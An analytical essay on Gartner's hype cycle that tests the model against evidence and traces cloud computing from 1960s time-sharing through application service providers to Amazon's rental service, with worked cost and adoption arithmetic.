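# Technology hype cycles: what happened to cloud computing, big data and machine learning, and what it suggests about AI adoption

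## What the hype cycle claims and how Gartner draws it

The hype cycle is a curve that Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, uses to describe how expectations of a new technology change over time. Expectations rise quickly, collapse, and then recover more slowly to a lasting level. A technology's use can grow while it loses attention, as happened with cloud computing, so a collapse in expectations doesn't necessarily mean that people stopped using it. Jain, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, showed students a Google Trends graph in which searches for "cloud computing" had already passed their peak by September 2013 (Jain 2013). In 2014, 17.8% of enterprises in the European Union paid for cloud services, and by 2025 the share was 52.7%, according to official figures in The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*.

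The two sets of numbers cover different people. Jain noted that the searches came mostly from India, so the comparison cannot show that attention and use diverged within one group. Still, most of the European take-up came after searches had peaked.

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over a network and paying for what one uses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's formal 2011 definition, quoted in IEEE Computer Society's *cloud computing* (2017), describes a shared pool of servers, storage and applications that customers can draw on and release quickly with very little management effort. European businesses mostly buy it to host their email, according to *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Big data is the collection and analysis of data sets too large or too varied for the ordinary databases of the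 time. Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Generative AI is the branch of machine learning that produces text, images, code or other content.

### Fenn's chart, stage by stage

Jackie Fenn was in her first year as a Gartner analyst when she drew the curve for a January 1995 report titled "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". She had noticed that press coverage of a technology would rise and then fall, often to nothing, and that the technology would turn up again a year or two later. Her colleague Mark Raskino tells the story in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* and says she took the mood of the stage names from *The Lord of the Rings*, though Fenn herself has named *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Word Spy's dictionary entry *hype cycle* traces the phrase to Fenn's report and credits Howard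 Fosdick with the earlier term "hype curve". By August 1995, a New York newspaper was quoting an analyst who applied Fenn's phrase to the stock-market debut of Netscape, the browser company.

Gartner's first chart put the "information superhighway" near the top of the curve, according to Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022). Machine Learning Times notes that the chart also included object-oriented programming, which is now commonplace, and "emergent computing", which the public has forgotten.

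Eight years later, Linden and Fenn tied each stage to events in the market in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003). The cycle starts with a trigger, which may be a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release that gets people talking. Usually nobody can buy a working product yet. Then the press speculates, and the first expensive, hard-to-use products come out. Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected the chips inside to eventually cost about $5.

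At the peak of inflated expectations, start-ups crowd into the market. Many companies study the technology, but almost none adopt it. According to an early description of this stage, which Word Spy reproduces, only conference organisers and magazine publishers make money.

The trough of disillusionment begins after the first products fail publicly. Reporters lose interest except for the occasional cautionary tale, and suppliers merge or go out of business. Trials continue, the surviving suppliers fix what early customers complained about, and some of those customers find the technology useful. On the slope of enlightenment, second- and third-generation products arrive, along with methods and tools that make them easier to install. Well under 5% of potential customers use the technology at the start of the slope, compared with about 30% at the start of the plateau of productivity, when adoption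 is growing fastest. The plateau's height depends on whether the technology is useful to nearly everyone or only to a niche.

Linden and Fenn also described what comes after the plateau, which the familiar drawing leaves out. Once a technology has millions of users, the hype disappears and only specialist magazines still write about the technology. A technology that nobody discusses may therefore be in the trough, or it may be so well established that it is no longer news, and an observer who has only search data cannot tell which. If Linden and Fenn's thresholds apply to European enterprises as a whole, cloud computing was already well up the slope in 2014.

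In 1995 Fenn wrote of an "inevitable cycle of hype and disillusionment". Linden and Fenn held that most technologies conform because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". Only the fall into disillusionment is inevitable in this account, since Raskino put the share of innovations that eventually reach the plateau at about 40%.

Linden and Fenn also allowed for many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as instant messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, among which they counted artificial intelligence and intelligent agents, alternate repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghost" technologies such as interactive television work well enough, but too few people adopt them. Other technologies die out when a rival overtakes them. The timetable varies too, from two to four years for fast technologies to five to eight for normal ones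 and one or two decades for slow ones. Raskino gave a range of 10 to 30 years. With so many exceptions and no fixed timetable, it is hard to think of a history that could not be made to fit the cycle afterwards. Anyone who wants to test the cycle has to decide beforehand what would count as a peak, a trough and a recovery.

### Two curves on one axis

The hype cycle's lopsided shape comes from adding two curves together. The first is a bell curve of enthusiasm, which rises and then falls. The second is an S-curve of the technology's improvement, which is slow at first, then fast, then almost flat. The total dips if enthusiasm fades before the technology improves. In fast-track cases, the technology improves while enthusiasm is still high, so there is little or no trough. Linden and Fenn explained instant messaging's fast track in much the same way.

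Accounts differ on what the second curve measures. In their 2008 book *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, Fenn and Raskino define it as performance. In The Irish Times, Raskino described it as take-up, with a long tail of early users, then a surge, then a levelling off. Linden and Fenn drew performance and adoption as two separate curves and set the hype cycle beside both. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a paper on an earlier wave of AI, calls it "technological maturity" in one passage and "technology diffusion" in another. It concludes that the literature has only sketched how the two curves interact. The difference matters because, as the ghosts show, a technology can work well without selling.

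Gartner has also relabeled the vertical axis, which was "visibility" in 2003 and is now "expectations". Raskino said that he and his colleagues thought "long and hard" about it and decided that visibility was only a symptom, and that the curve tracks people's belief in the future value of a technology.

The choice of label matters mainly on the right half of the chart, since publicity and belief tend to rise and fall together on the left. A technology that has become routine gets hardly any publicity, so a curve of visibility should sink again after the plateau, whereas belief in the technology's value could stay level for decades. The heights of two dots on the same chart can't be compared either. Linden and Fenn explained that each technology has its own scale, so mesh networking at the very top of its curve might get less notice than Web services.

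### Who places the dots

Gartner plots kinds of technology, such as mobile commerce, rather than individual products, such as the iPhone. When Raskino spoke to The Irish Times, the firm had published 90 hype cycles in the previous year and kept profiles of 1,963 items. Gartner has no formula for turning data into a position on the curve.

The best evidence on how technologies get their positions on the chart comes from interviews. Pollock and Williams (2026) report more than 140 interviews between 2009 and 2024 in the *Appendix Research Design and Methods* of their book *After Hype*. More than 26 were with current and former Gartner analysts. They also spoke to Fenn and to the firm's founder, Gideon Gartner, and obtained eight internal documents on the chart's methodology.

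Each dot on a chart represents a technology and is the responsibility of the analyst who follows that field. That analyst has to defend the dot's position to peers who demand evidence, even where evidence is hard to find. The three or four people named on the finished chart have to collect dots from dozens of colleagues, a job one analyst compared to herding cats. Another said that any given chart was the result of 50 or 60 people "debating and infighting", and that as many as 400 played a part in some charts.

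The analysts base these arguments on financial forecasts, briefings from suppliers, conversations with clients about what they plan to adopt, press coverage, and sometimes Google Trends. Raskino also lists stock-market activity. One analyst called the final placement a "judgment call".

The mixture also changes along the curve. Linden and Fenn wrote that hype largely decides a technology's position early on, when little else is known, while evidence of maturity and adoption counts for more later. Dots near the peak and the plateau therefore rest on different kinds of evidence, though they look alike. Gartner can also place one technology at two points at once, as it did in 2003, when it had speech recognition on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

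Gartner's house rules also affect where the dots go. One analyst explained that dots never move backwards because that would mean admitting a mistake, although Gartner did move two AI entries back in 2024. Another described a three-year limit on how long an entry may stay on a chart, which analysts introduced to clear out "perennial favourites" and make room for new entries. A third said that less experienced colleagues feel they must move their dots forward every year, sometimes without real evidence that anything has changed. Some of the dots' steady movement to the right is therefore office habit. Some technologies were also missing from the charts when including them would have mattered. Gartner's analysts largely missed the smartphone, for example, and now use it as a warning to new staff.

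These accounts come from people describing their own work, mostly anonymously. Pollock was also close to the trade, having won a seat on the board of an association for the staff technology suppliers employ to deal with analysts. This gave Pollock access that outsiders rarely get. The admissions of error are probably the most reliable part, since the analysts had no reason to invent them.

### The commercial interest, and Fenn's mirror

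Anyone can find the chart online, but Gartner reserves the research behind it for paying clients, and markets that research as a way to reduce the risk of investing in technology. Linden and Fenn summarized the chart's message as a warning not to buy a technology just because it is in fashion, and not to ignore one just because it has gone out of fashion. That message suits a subscription business, because a company that follows it will want yearly updates on where each technology stands. Gartner also sorts companies into aggressive, moderate and conservative adopters (types A, B and C) and gives each type different advice on when to adopt a technology.

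Linden and Fenn recommended the chart for teaching companies to expect excitement and disappointment. For deciding which technologies a company should put first, they suggested other methods that rate the options against each other.

Fenn answers the charge of salesmanship by calling the chart "a mirror held up to reality". She says booms and busts are as old as recorded history, citing tulips and railways. She is right that a commercial motive does not make a pattern false, but the chart can also influence the market it describes. Gartner's analysts told their interviewers that suppliers sometimes change their plans to suit the chart, and one analyst had worked with large American banks that based their innovation spending partly on it. If enough companies behave like that, a technology's position on the chart helps cause what happens next, and a later match between chart and market is weaker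 evidence that Gartner foresaw the outcome.

Fenn also counts as validation a colleague's（Alexander Droibik's) use of the curve in 1999 to forecast the dotcom crash. The forecast was good, but one success, remembered because it was a success, cannot establish a general pattern. That requires a count across many technologies, including failures.

### Attention, expectations, adoption and realised value

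People who argue over whether a technology is "overhyped" tend to slide between four quantities.

Attention is how much people write about a technology, search for it or discuss it. The usual source is Google Trends, which is free and goes back to 2004. But it shows relative interest rather than the number of searches, and its data doesn't separate searches by buyers from searches out of curiosity.

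Expectations are what people say a technology will do, and by when. The natural source is dated forecasts from companies, analysts or surveys of experts, because a reader can check a forecast once its date has passed. Raskino's "future expected value" is an expectation in this sense, although Gartner estimates it partly from media citations, which measure attention.

Adoption is the share of people or organisations that use a technology, or how intensively they use it. For European companies, the standard source is the annual survey that Eurostat coordinates, which covers cloud computing, data analytics and artificial intelligence. Finland's part of the survey leaves out micro-enterprises. The headline share of firms using cloud computing also counts a firm that rents only email the same as one that runs all its systems in the cloud.

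Realised value is the measured improvement in output, cost, health or profit. Company accounts are a typical but poor source, because they seldom isolate the effect of a single technology. For example, a firm that moved its email to the cloud in 2014 knows what it pays each month but can only estimate what its own servers would have cost by now.

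## Do technologies follow the curve?

Some technologies follow the curve, but most probably don't. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) made the fullest academic check in *The hype cycle model*. They gathered 23 published results on whether a particular technology had gone through a hype cycle, and followed entries on Gartner's charts from year to year.

The original researchers reported a complete cycle of peak, disappointment and recovery in nine of the 23 results (39%). Dedehayir and Steinert accepted only four of those nine, or 17% of the total. The gap shows how much the rate depends on what counts as a trough or a recovery. The sample should also have favoured the curve, because researchers looking for hype tend to pick technologies that were famous for it.

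Some better evidence supports Gartner. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes how Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuel technologies they studied. They recorded what people promised and predicted, which reflects expectations more closely than a count of newspaper articles does. But eight years is barely long enough to observe a recovery, if Linden and Fenn were right that a normal technology takes five to eight years to go through the whole cycle.

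That timetable did badly in Dedehayir and Steinert's own test. The 46 energy technologies they took from Gartner's charts advanced by an average of 0.23 of a stage a year, a pace at which five stages take about 22 years. Energy equipment is slow and expensive to build, so software may not move at the same speed, and Linden and Fenn did allow one or two decades for slow technologies. The result is still awkward for Gartner, because the 0.23 comes from its own placements. Those placements probably overstate the real progress, given the office habits that push dots forward.

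Dedehayir and Steinert also objected that the curve adds together two others, one for expectations and one for maturity, that have no common unit. Suppose an analyst scores enthusiasm and performance out of 10 each. Over two years enthusiasm falls from 10 to 2 while performance rises from 2 to 6, so the total drops from 12 to 8 and the chart has a trough. If the analyst scores performance out of 30 instead, it rises from 6 to 18, the total rises from 16 to 20, and the trough disappears, even though the technology is the same. Gartner never has to choose a scale openly, because it draws the same curve for every technology.

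Dedehayir and Steinert wanted to keep the idea of hype but were less committed to the hype cycle model. They suggested marking peaks, disappointments and recoveries on the life-cycle curves that researchers already use. A sudden rush of patents or research spending, for example, could mean that companies are reacting more to each other than to the technology. Different groups might also have separate hypes, since early adopters read technical publications and late adopters mostly read the general press.

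### How many come back

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, couldn't find a review of how Gartner's old charts had turned out, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He found that few technologies in the charts from 2000 onwards had gone through anything recognisable as a hype cycle, and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the period's important technologies early on.

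The Economist extended the exercise in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) and called the full cycle "a rarity". Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others became widely used without the slump, and some boomed, crashed and stayed down. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not recover.

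These two estimates are consistent if they describe the same set of technologies and if "rising again" means reaching widespread use. In that case, four in ten of the technologies that enter the trough recover, and those recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies, so about half of all technologies must enter the trough.

These figures start from different points in the hype cycle, which matters a lot when comparing them. Raskino estimated that about 40% of innovations in general reach the plateau, while The Economist's similar figure is the recovery rate for those already in the trough. Dahlen (2025), in a blog post for corporate readers, puts the share at 31% for technologies at the peak and says the successful ones take seven years or more. The blog post is much weaker evidence than The Economist's count, though its figure isn't very different.

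*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites work by Kaivo-Oja from 2020 on 151 emerging technologies, most of which reportedly moved through all five stages before they won widespread acceptance. This is hard to reconcile with "perhaps a fifth". The findings may differ because the samples do. A study of technologies that ended up widely accepted can describe the route they took, but not how likely a technology is to become widely accepted. And if the stages came from Gartner's charts, where technologies move almost only forwards, any technology that stays on the charts long enough will pass through every stage more or less by construction.

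Gartner's choice of entries distorts any count based on its charts. Its analysts pick technologies they think will matter to clients, which are often ones people are already talking about. Technologies that spread quietly are likely to be missing, so slumps look more common than they are. Gartner also lists many fads that soon die, which lowers the recovery rate. Nobody has measured how far these two errors cancel out.

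Some technologies disappear from Gartner's chart before they reach the plateau. The Register (2014) noted that only one technology, speech recognition, was on the plateau of that year's emerging technologies chart. Gartner limits how long an entry may stay, so a technology that disappears from the trough may have died, or it may have succeeded after Gartner stopped following it. Anyone counting how many technologies follow the curve has to find out which happened, often for products that have since changed names.

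A count that ends too early can also class slow technologies as failures. In June 2002, Gartner's *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle* (Fenn, 2002) reported that some "long-time trough residents", such as internet telephony, were finally moving up the slope. Someone counting a year earlier would have put internet telephony among the failures. Fenn also found the trough unusually full that year, because so many technologies had entered the market during the investment boom of the late 1990s. A count that stops just after a boom will include many recent technologies that have had no time to recover.

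This error can be large. If ten technologies entered the trough every January from 2000 to 2015, and six of each ten recovered exactly eight years later, the true recovery rate would be 60%. But a count at the end of 2015 would find 160 entries and only 48 recoveries, or 30%, because technologies that entered after 2007 would not yet have had eight years to recover. Following each year's entrants for the same length of time would correct this. Without that correction, The Economist's six in ten is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the share of technologies that never return. The wait can be long, as with speech recognition, which looked almost ready on Gartner's first chart in 1995 but took decades more to mature.

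### Different technologies, different hypes

Anyone who counts the technologies that complete the cycle assumes that every hype has the same shape. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, asked whether that is true. They compared internet telephony with gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, and with high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance and don't need to be as cold as older superconductors. The three differ in the kind of technology and in the setting where people would use it. An internet phone call needs a network and software, whereas a gene therapy has to get through clinical trials.

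Van Lente and colleagues found that hype patterns varied "a lot" across their three cases. Three cases are too few to estimate any rates, but they are enough to make a single standard curve look doubtful. They also concluded that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. This seems plausible, because a failed project does less damage if people still believe in the wider field, and more if the field's reputation depended on that project.

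Ruef and Markard reported a similar finding in *What Happens after a Hype?* (2010), a study of stationary fuel cells, which generate electricity and heat inside buildings. Press attention fell after its peak, but expectations did not fall to match. The "trough of disillusionment" combines the two, whereas charts of media mentions or internet searches measure only attention. Journalists may drop a subject because they have stopped believing in it, or just because they have already written about it.

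Attention can even collapse while a technology is doing very well. As an illustration, suppose that adoption follows a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, with a growth rate of 1 a year. If F is the share of people who use the technology and t is the number of years since half of them had it, then

F = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

New adoption per year is F × (1 − F). Suppose also that the press covers only new adoption, so attention rises and falls with it.

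| Years after the midpoint | Share using the technology | New adoption, percentage points a year | Attention, compared with its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 10.5 | 42% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.8 | 7% |

In the two years after the midpoint, use rises from 50% to 88% while attention falls by 58%. No one in this example is disappointed or has stopped using the technology; attention falls because the press has fewer new users to write about.

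The example doesn't explain Gartner's peak, however. Attention in the example is highest when half the population has adopted the technology, whereas Gartner puts the peak at a time when hardly anyone has. Attention also never recovers in the example. But the arithmetic does show that a fall in attention doesn't by itself prove there is a trough. Distinguishing a trough from continued adoption requires figures on use for the same population over the same years.

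### What could produce the pattern

In threshold models of imitation, each firm adopts a technology once a large enough share of its peers has done so, and a small group that needs little persuading can trigger adoption by everyone else. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) distinguishes firms that copy whatever is common from firms that look at whether it is bringing benefits. The first group copies to look respectable and to feel less uncertain, as firms also do when they follow management fads.

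Imitation alone doesn't produce a hype cycle. Shi and Herniman point out that the classic diffusion models rest on imitation and word of mouth, yet produce an S-curve, which never dips. They argue that these models leave out expectations. An expectation can form before there is anything to try, whereas a perception comes from experience, either one's own or a satisfied customer's. They place most of the hype curve in the period before people have that experience. When solid information is scarce, hopeful claims meet little resistance. Once the first results come in, people compare them with what they had been led to expect, and the disappointment changes what they expect next.

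Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, modelled unmet expectations mathematically. In their model, the public shares a pool of pieces of information about a new technology, and the number of pieces in the pool measures collective enthusiasm. Every piece is favourable when it enters. A fixed number of experts keep taking out the oldest piece and reading it. If it has waited less than a set time T, it is still favourable, and the expert puts it back as new. If it has waited longer than T, drawbacks have had time to emerge, and the expert discards it.

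Suppose, for illustration, that 20 new pieces arrive each month, the experts can read 100 a month, and T is six months. At first the experts put everything back, so the pool grows by 20 a month. After 30 months it holds 600 pieces, so a piece that joins the queue then will wait six months, and everything that joins just after it will turn sceptical. Because those pieces are at the back of the queue, the pool keeps growing for another six months, to 720. When they reach the front, the experts start discarding 100 a month, and the pool shrinks to 120 in seven and a half months.

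In Hashemi and colleagues' model, enthusiasm takes three years to build and less than eight months to collapse, without any bad news from outside. The collapse results from a delay, because people stay enthusiastic after the information that will disappoint them is already on its way. The model deliberately leaves out the technology's own progress. With these numbers, enthusiasm would start building again after the collapse even if the product had not improved.

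*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, models hype and technological improvement together. Expectations respond to how well the technology seems to perform, media coverage amplifies them, and adoption funds further improvement. In preliminary runs, expectations overshoot, adoption slows for a while after the disappointment, and then it picks up as the technology improves. The depth and timing of the slump depend heavily on how strongly the media react, how slowly people revise their expectations and how quickly developers learn. The model has yet to be checked against industry data, so it shows only that these feedbacks could produce a hype cycle.

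*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), named after the periods when interest in artificial intelligence and funding for it dried up, models supply, demand and investment together. In the model, too much investment in a technology makes the system swing between boom and bust. Progress in one technology can also raise the potential of related ones, so a technology counted as having recovered from the trough could have done so because of an advance in another technology.

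*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) derives hype-shaped curves from the growth in research impact. In a test on publications about organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in many phone screens, the fit was qualitative. The paper also objects that people treat the popularity of Gartner's curve as proof of it.

Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) go furthest, arguing in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can generate the whole hype cycle, including the recovery, whether or not the technology matures or spreads. This undermines the slope of enlightenment, the most reassuring part of Gartner's account, because a rise in optimism after a slump could be purely social and so doesn't show that the product has improved.

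Social dynamics could produce this curve, but that doesn't show that they did so for any particular technology. Delay, media feedback, too much investment and social influence can all produce roughly the same peak and fall, so we can't identify the cause from the shape alone. We also need evidence other than expectations. If better products cause the recovery, measured performance or use should improve at about the same time, but neither has to improve if only the mood has changed.

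### Why firms buy at the peak anyway

Companies keep buying whatever technology is in fashion despite these poor odds. Ping Wang's *Chasing the Hottest IT* (2010) examines what they gain, using ten years of press coverage and technology budgets for 109 large companies. Wang defines an IT fashion as a temporary shared belief that an information technology is new, efficient and at the forefront of practice.

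Companies whose names the press linked with fashionable technologies performed no better than others, but they had better reputations and their executives earned more in the near term. Companies that invested in those technologies also gained in reputation and executive pay. Their performance was worse in the short term but better in the long term.

These are associations among large firms, and a well-run company might both invest early and do well later for other reasons. Even so, they suggest that a manager who buys at the peak isn't necessarily making a mistake. The manager gets the credit straight away, while the company bears the early cost and waits for the benefit. Wang's results also suggest that the trough is a risky time to judge a purchase. A company that gives up after two bad years may be abandoning a technology it has already paid for just before the benefits arrive, although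 it would have had the same two bad years with one of the six in ten technologies that, according to The Economist, never recover from the trough.

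## Cloud computing, from time-sharing to today

Whether cloud computing went through a hype cycle depends partly on where its history starts. Amazon began renting out computing by the hour in 2006, and customers have shown no sign of leaving in large numbers since. But companies had already tried twice to sell computing remotely, in the 1960s and again around 1999, and each time a boom in young technology companies ended in a crash.

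### The computer utility

The first attempt at cloud computing grew out of time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. The machine switches between their programs so quickly that each person seems to have it to themselves. A group at MIT first demonstrated time-sharing in November 1961, according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*, and by 1967 the Pentagon's research agency was paying for more than a dozen time-sharing projects.

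In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) imagined an "information utility" that would sell computing much as power companies sell electricity. Shops would use it to check a customer's credit, insurers would price each policy individually, and stock exchanges could do without specialists on the trading floor. But Greenberger also saw that because computation can't be stored, a utility would have to own enough machines to meet peak demand and pay for them while they sat idle.

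Sharing made economic sense because of Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. If $100,000 buys one unit of power, ten companies that each spend $100,000 get ten units between them. If they pool their money and buy a single $1 million machine, they get 100. Each unit then costs a tenth as much, though the cost of connecting everyone to the machine could cancel the saving.

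General Electric projected that 75% of all computers would support time-sharing by 1970. Business Week expected the time-sharing market to grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion in five years, which implies growth of 163% a year. General Electric's managers also believed that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power station.

Investors were just as keen on computer companies in general. Shares in University Computing, a Dallas start-up, rose from $1.50 to $155 in three years. Then interest rates rose in January 1969, funding became scarce, and many young computer companies closed or sold themselves. In 1970 General Electric sold Honeywell all its computer operations except time-sharing in the United States and Canada. General Electric turned down as much as $200 million for the time-sharing business, which had never made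 a profit.

Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2008), in *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985*, show that time-sharing remained a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolete. *History of Computer Communications* attributes time-sharing's decline to telephone charges, which made it unprofitable once the customer was more than about 100 miles from the computer. Those charges can't be the whole explanation, because the industry outlived its crash by more than a decade.

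People who worked in the time-sharing business mostly blame the personal computer for its decline. In the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009), Mike Wyman of Interactive Data recalled that departments left first, once they could buy their own minicomputers. Nick Rawlings of National CSS blamed PC software, because nobody would pay even $5 an hour to connect to a spreadsheet when they could run Lotus 1-2-3 on their desk. The internet came too late to be the main cause, since by then, Wyman said, "we were already dead and buried."

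Ann Hardy of Tymshare explained the decline of time-sharing by saying that Grosch's law "was repealed". Integrated circuits cut the cost of computing power about a hundredfold between 1965 and 1975. Once a small machine offered as much power per dollar as a large one, companies had much less reason to share. Interactive Data survived because it also sold access to databases, which customers couldn't get by buying a computer.

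### Renting software in 1999

In the second attempt, companies rented out programs rather than computing time. These application service providers, or ASPs, ran complicated business software on their own machines and let customers use it over a network for a regular fee. They promised to save customers the cost and trouble of installing and maintaining the software.

ASP revenue in 2000 fell far short of expectations. Singh, in *Software strategy*, a note for the consulting firm Bain, writes that 500 new ASPs raised more than $10 billion that year, when the industry was expected to take in over $6 billion. He says revenue came to less than a tenth of earlier projections. Newcomb (2001), in *ASP Revenues Near $1B Last Year*, reports a higher estimate of $986 million from the market research firm IDC, which is still only about a sixth of $6 billion. IDC then forecast that revenue would grow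 89% a year, to almost $24 billion by 2005.

The leading ASPs were losing several dollars for every dollar they took in. CIO's *Boy, Was That Fast!* (2000) reported that in 1999 USinternetworking lost $103 million on revenue of $35 million, and its rival Corio lost $45 million on $5.8 million. They planned to spread the cost by running the same software for many customers. But a chemicals company and a car maker wanted different things from it, and the ASP's flat fees did not cover the cost of each change. Singh adds that companies were afraid to let important data and programs outside their own networks.

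SAP and Intel set up Pandesic in 1997 to rent out software for online shops. It had better backing than almost anyone, but it had problems with its prices. It charged no separate installation fee and took 2% of its customers' online sales. Retailers' profit margins were about 7% at best, so Pandesic was asking for more than a quarter of their profit on those sales. Most large retailers stayed away, and about 80% of Pandesic's customers were small dotcoms. In July 2000 Pandesic told its customers that it was closing. The children's clothing maker OshKosh B'Gosh needed at least six months to switch, and Pandesic had promised only about six months of support.

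Yet customers' spending on ASPs did not collapse. *Taking a Flexible Approach to ASPs* puts it at $4.2 billion in 2004, well short of the $7.8 billion people had expected in 2001 but more than four times IDC's figure for 2000. The 2000 and 2004 figures may cover slightly different things, but that probably does not explain a fourfold rise.

Some application service providers also recovered. USinternetworking emerged from bankruptcy in 2002 with an $81.25 million investment (Musich, 2002, *ASPs are in Search of Better Footing*). Survivors such as Salesforce began calling their product "software as a service", eWeek noted, and some analysts count that as cloud computing. Anyone who looked for "application service provider" on later charts would have recorded a failure, even though the business had continued under another name.

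### What had changed by 2006

*Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that earlier computing services failed because customers couldn't start small, add capacity as needed and pay by the hour. Intel's service of 2000 and 2001, for example, required a negotiated contract and a longer commitment. Amazon's customers needed only a credit card. By early 2009 they could rent a basic server for 10 cents an hour and have it running in two to five minutes.

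Size had also become an advantage again. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had built huge data centres for their own websites, so they had the buildings, the software and the staff. Network capacity that cost $95 a month in a data centre with 1,000 servers cost $13 in one with about 50,000. One administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in the larger centre, compared with about 140 in the smaller. The saving now came from putting tens of thousands of cheap computers in the same place, rather than from buying a bigger computer, as it had under Grosch's law.

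Amazon also used virtual machines, which are software copies of a computer that run side by side on one physical server. This let Amazon rent one server to several customers at once, much as time-sharing companies had done, but each customer could now install its own software without disturbing the others, rather than having to use the provider's choice of programs.

### When renting is cheaper

Armbrust and colleagues explain the economics with a service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. An owner has to buy all 500. Let c be the owner's cost for each hour of each server, busy or idle, and let r be the hourly rental price. Over a day, the two options cost:

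Owning: 500 × 24 × c = 12,000c

Renting: 300 × 24 × r = 7,200r

Renting is cheaper as long as 7,200r is less than 12,000c, which means r must be less than 1.67c. The renter can therefore pay an hourly premium of up to 67% and still spend less than an owner. If owning a server costs 6 cents an hour, the break-even rental price is 10 cents an hour.

The same calculation works for any pattern of demand. The break-even price is the owner's cost multiplied by the ratio of peak demand to average demand.

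| Average demand as a share of the peak | Break-even rental price, as a multiple of the owner's hourly cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 60% | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates that servers in real data centres were busy only 5% to 20% of the time. Customers with such low usage could pay a provider at least five times the hourly cost of owning a server and still save money. This calculation assumes that renters switch servers on and off in perfect step with demand, which is hard to do in practice, but it also assumes that owners know exactly how high demand will peak.

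Companies that own their servers often don't know how many they will need. When the web service Animoto became available through Facebook, its demand rose from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days. Buying and installing new machines can take weeks, so a company that owned its servers would have had to turn most of those users away. Renting also suits large one-off jobs, because 1,000 servers for one hour cost the same as one server for 1,000 hours. An engineer at The Washington Post used 200 of Amazon's servers to convert 17,481 pages of Hillary Clinton's travel documents within nine hours of their release. The job took 1,407 server-hours, or about $141 at 10 cents per server-hour.

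For steady work, renting compares much less favourably with buying than Armbrust and colleagues' prices suggest. In 2008, $1 spent on a server bought 128 hours of processor time. They put the cost of renting the same amount from Amazon at $2.56, but their own figures (128 hours, two rented servers to match each processor, and 10 cents an hour per server) multiply to $25.60.

This slip changes the conclusion. Power, cooling and the building roughly double the owner's cost, from $1 to $2. If renting costs $2.56, it is 1.28 times as expensive as owning, and owning is cheaper only for a company that keeps its servers more than 78% busy. If renting costs $25.60, it is 12.8 times as expensive, and that threshold falls to about 8%. Neither version includes the wages of the people who maintain the servers, which would favor renting.

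The paper's storage comparison has a similar problem. It sets a one-time price of $6, for enough disk space to hold three copies of 10 gigabytes, against Amazon's monthly charge of $1.20 to $1.50 for keeping the data. After five months at most, the renter had spent as much as the buyer.

The Berkeley laboratory's backers included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. That is a reason for some caution about its enthusiasm, though Armbrust and colleagues also published a ranked list of ten obstacles. They put outages first, followed by the difficulty of moving to another provider and worries about confidentiality and audits. The remaining obstacles were:

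- slow and expensive data transfer
- unpredictable performance
- storage that doesn't grow and shrink easily
- bugs that appear only in very large systems
- the difficulty of adding capacity quickly enough
- damage to one customer's reputation from another's behaviour
- software licences that don't suit hourly use

The time needed to upload data could cancel out the whole benefit of renting servers. Armbrust and colleagues imagine a biology lab that produces 500 gigabytes of data per experiment and needs 50 hours to process it on its own computers. With 1,000 rented servers, the processing takes one hour, but the upload takes more than 55 at the speeds of the time. Sending the data on a disk by courier brings the total down to about 20 hours.

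### Gartner's dots and actual customers

Cloud computing spent several years near the top of Gartner's hype curve. In 2008 Gartner expected it to transform corporate computing within two to five years. By 2009 Gartner had placed it at the peak of inflated expectations, and Goldman (2009), in *Gartner*, quoted the firm calling the hype "deafening".

Cloud computing was still near the top of Gartner's hype cycle two years later. ITPro's *Gartner says cloud hype reaching highest level yet* (2011) reported more hype than ever, although Gartner had by then placed private cloud, cloud-style systems that a company runs for its own use, at the very top. Cloud computing began its descent in 2012, according to ITPro's *Cloud computing users may be disillusioned says Gartner*. In 2014 SiliconANGLE described it as "up to its neck" in the trough of disillusionment.

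In 2014, 17.8% of EU enterprises paid for cloud services. By Linden and Fenn's thresholds, that level of use put cloud computing on the slope of enlightenment, though Gartner placed it in the trough of disillusionment that year.

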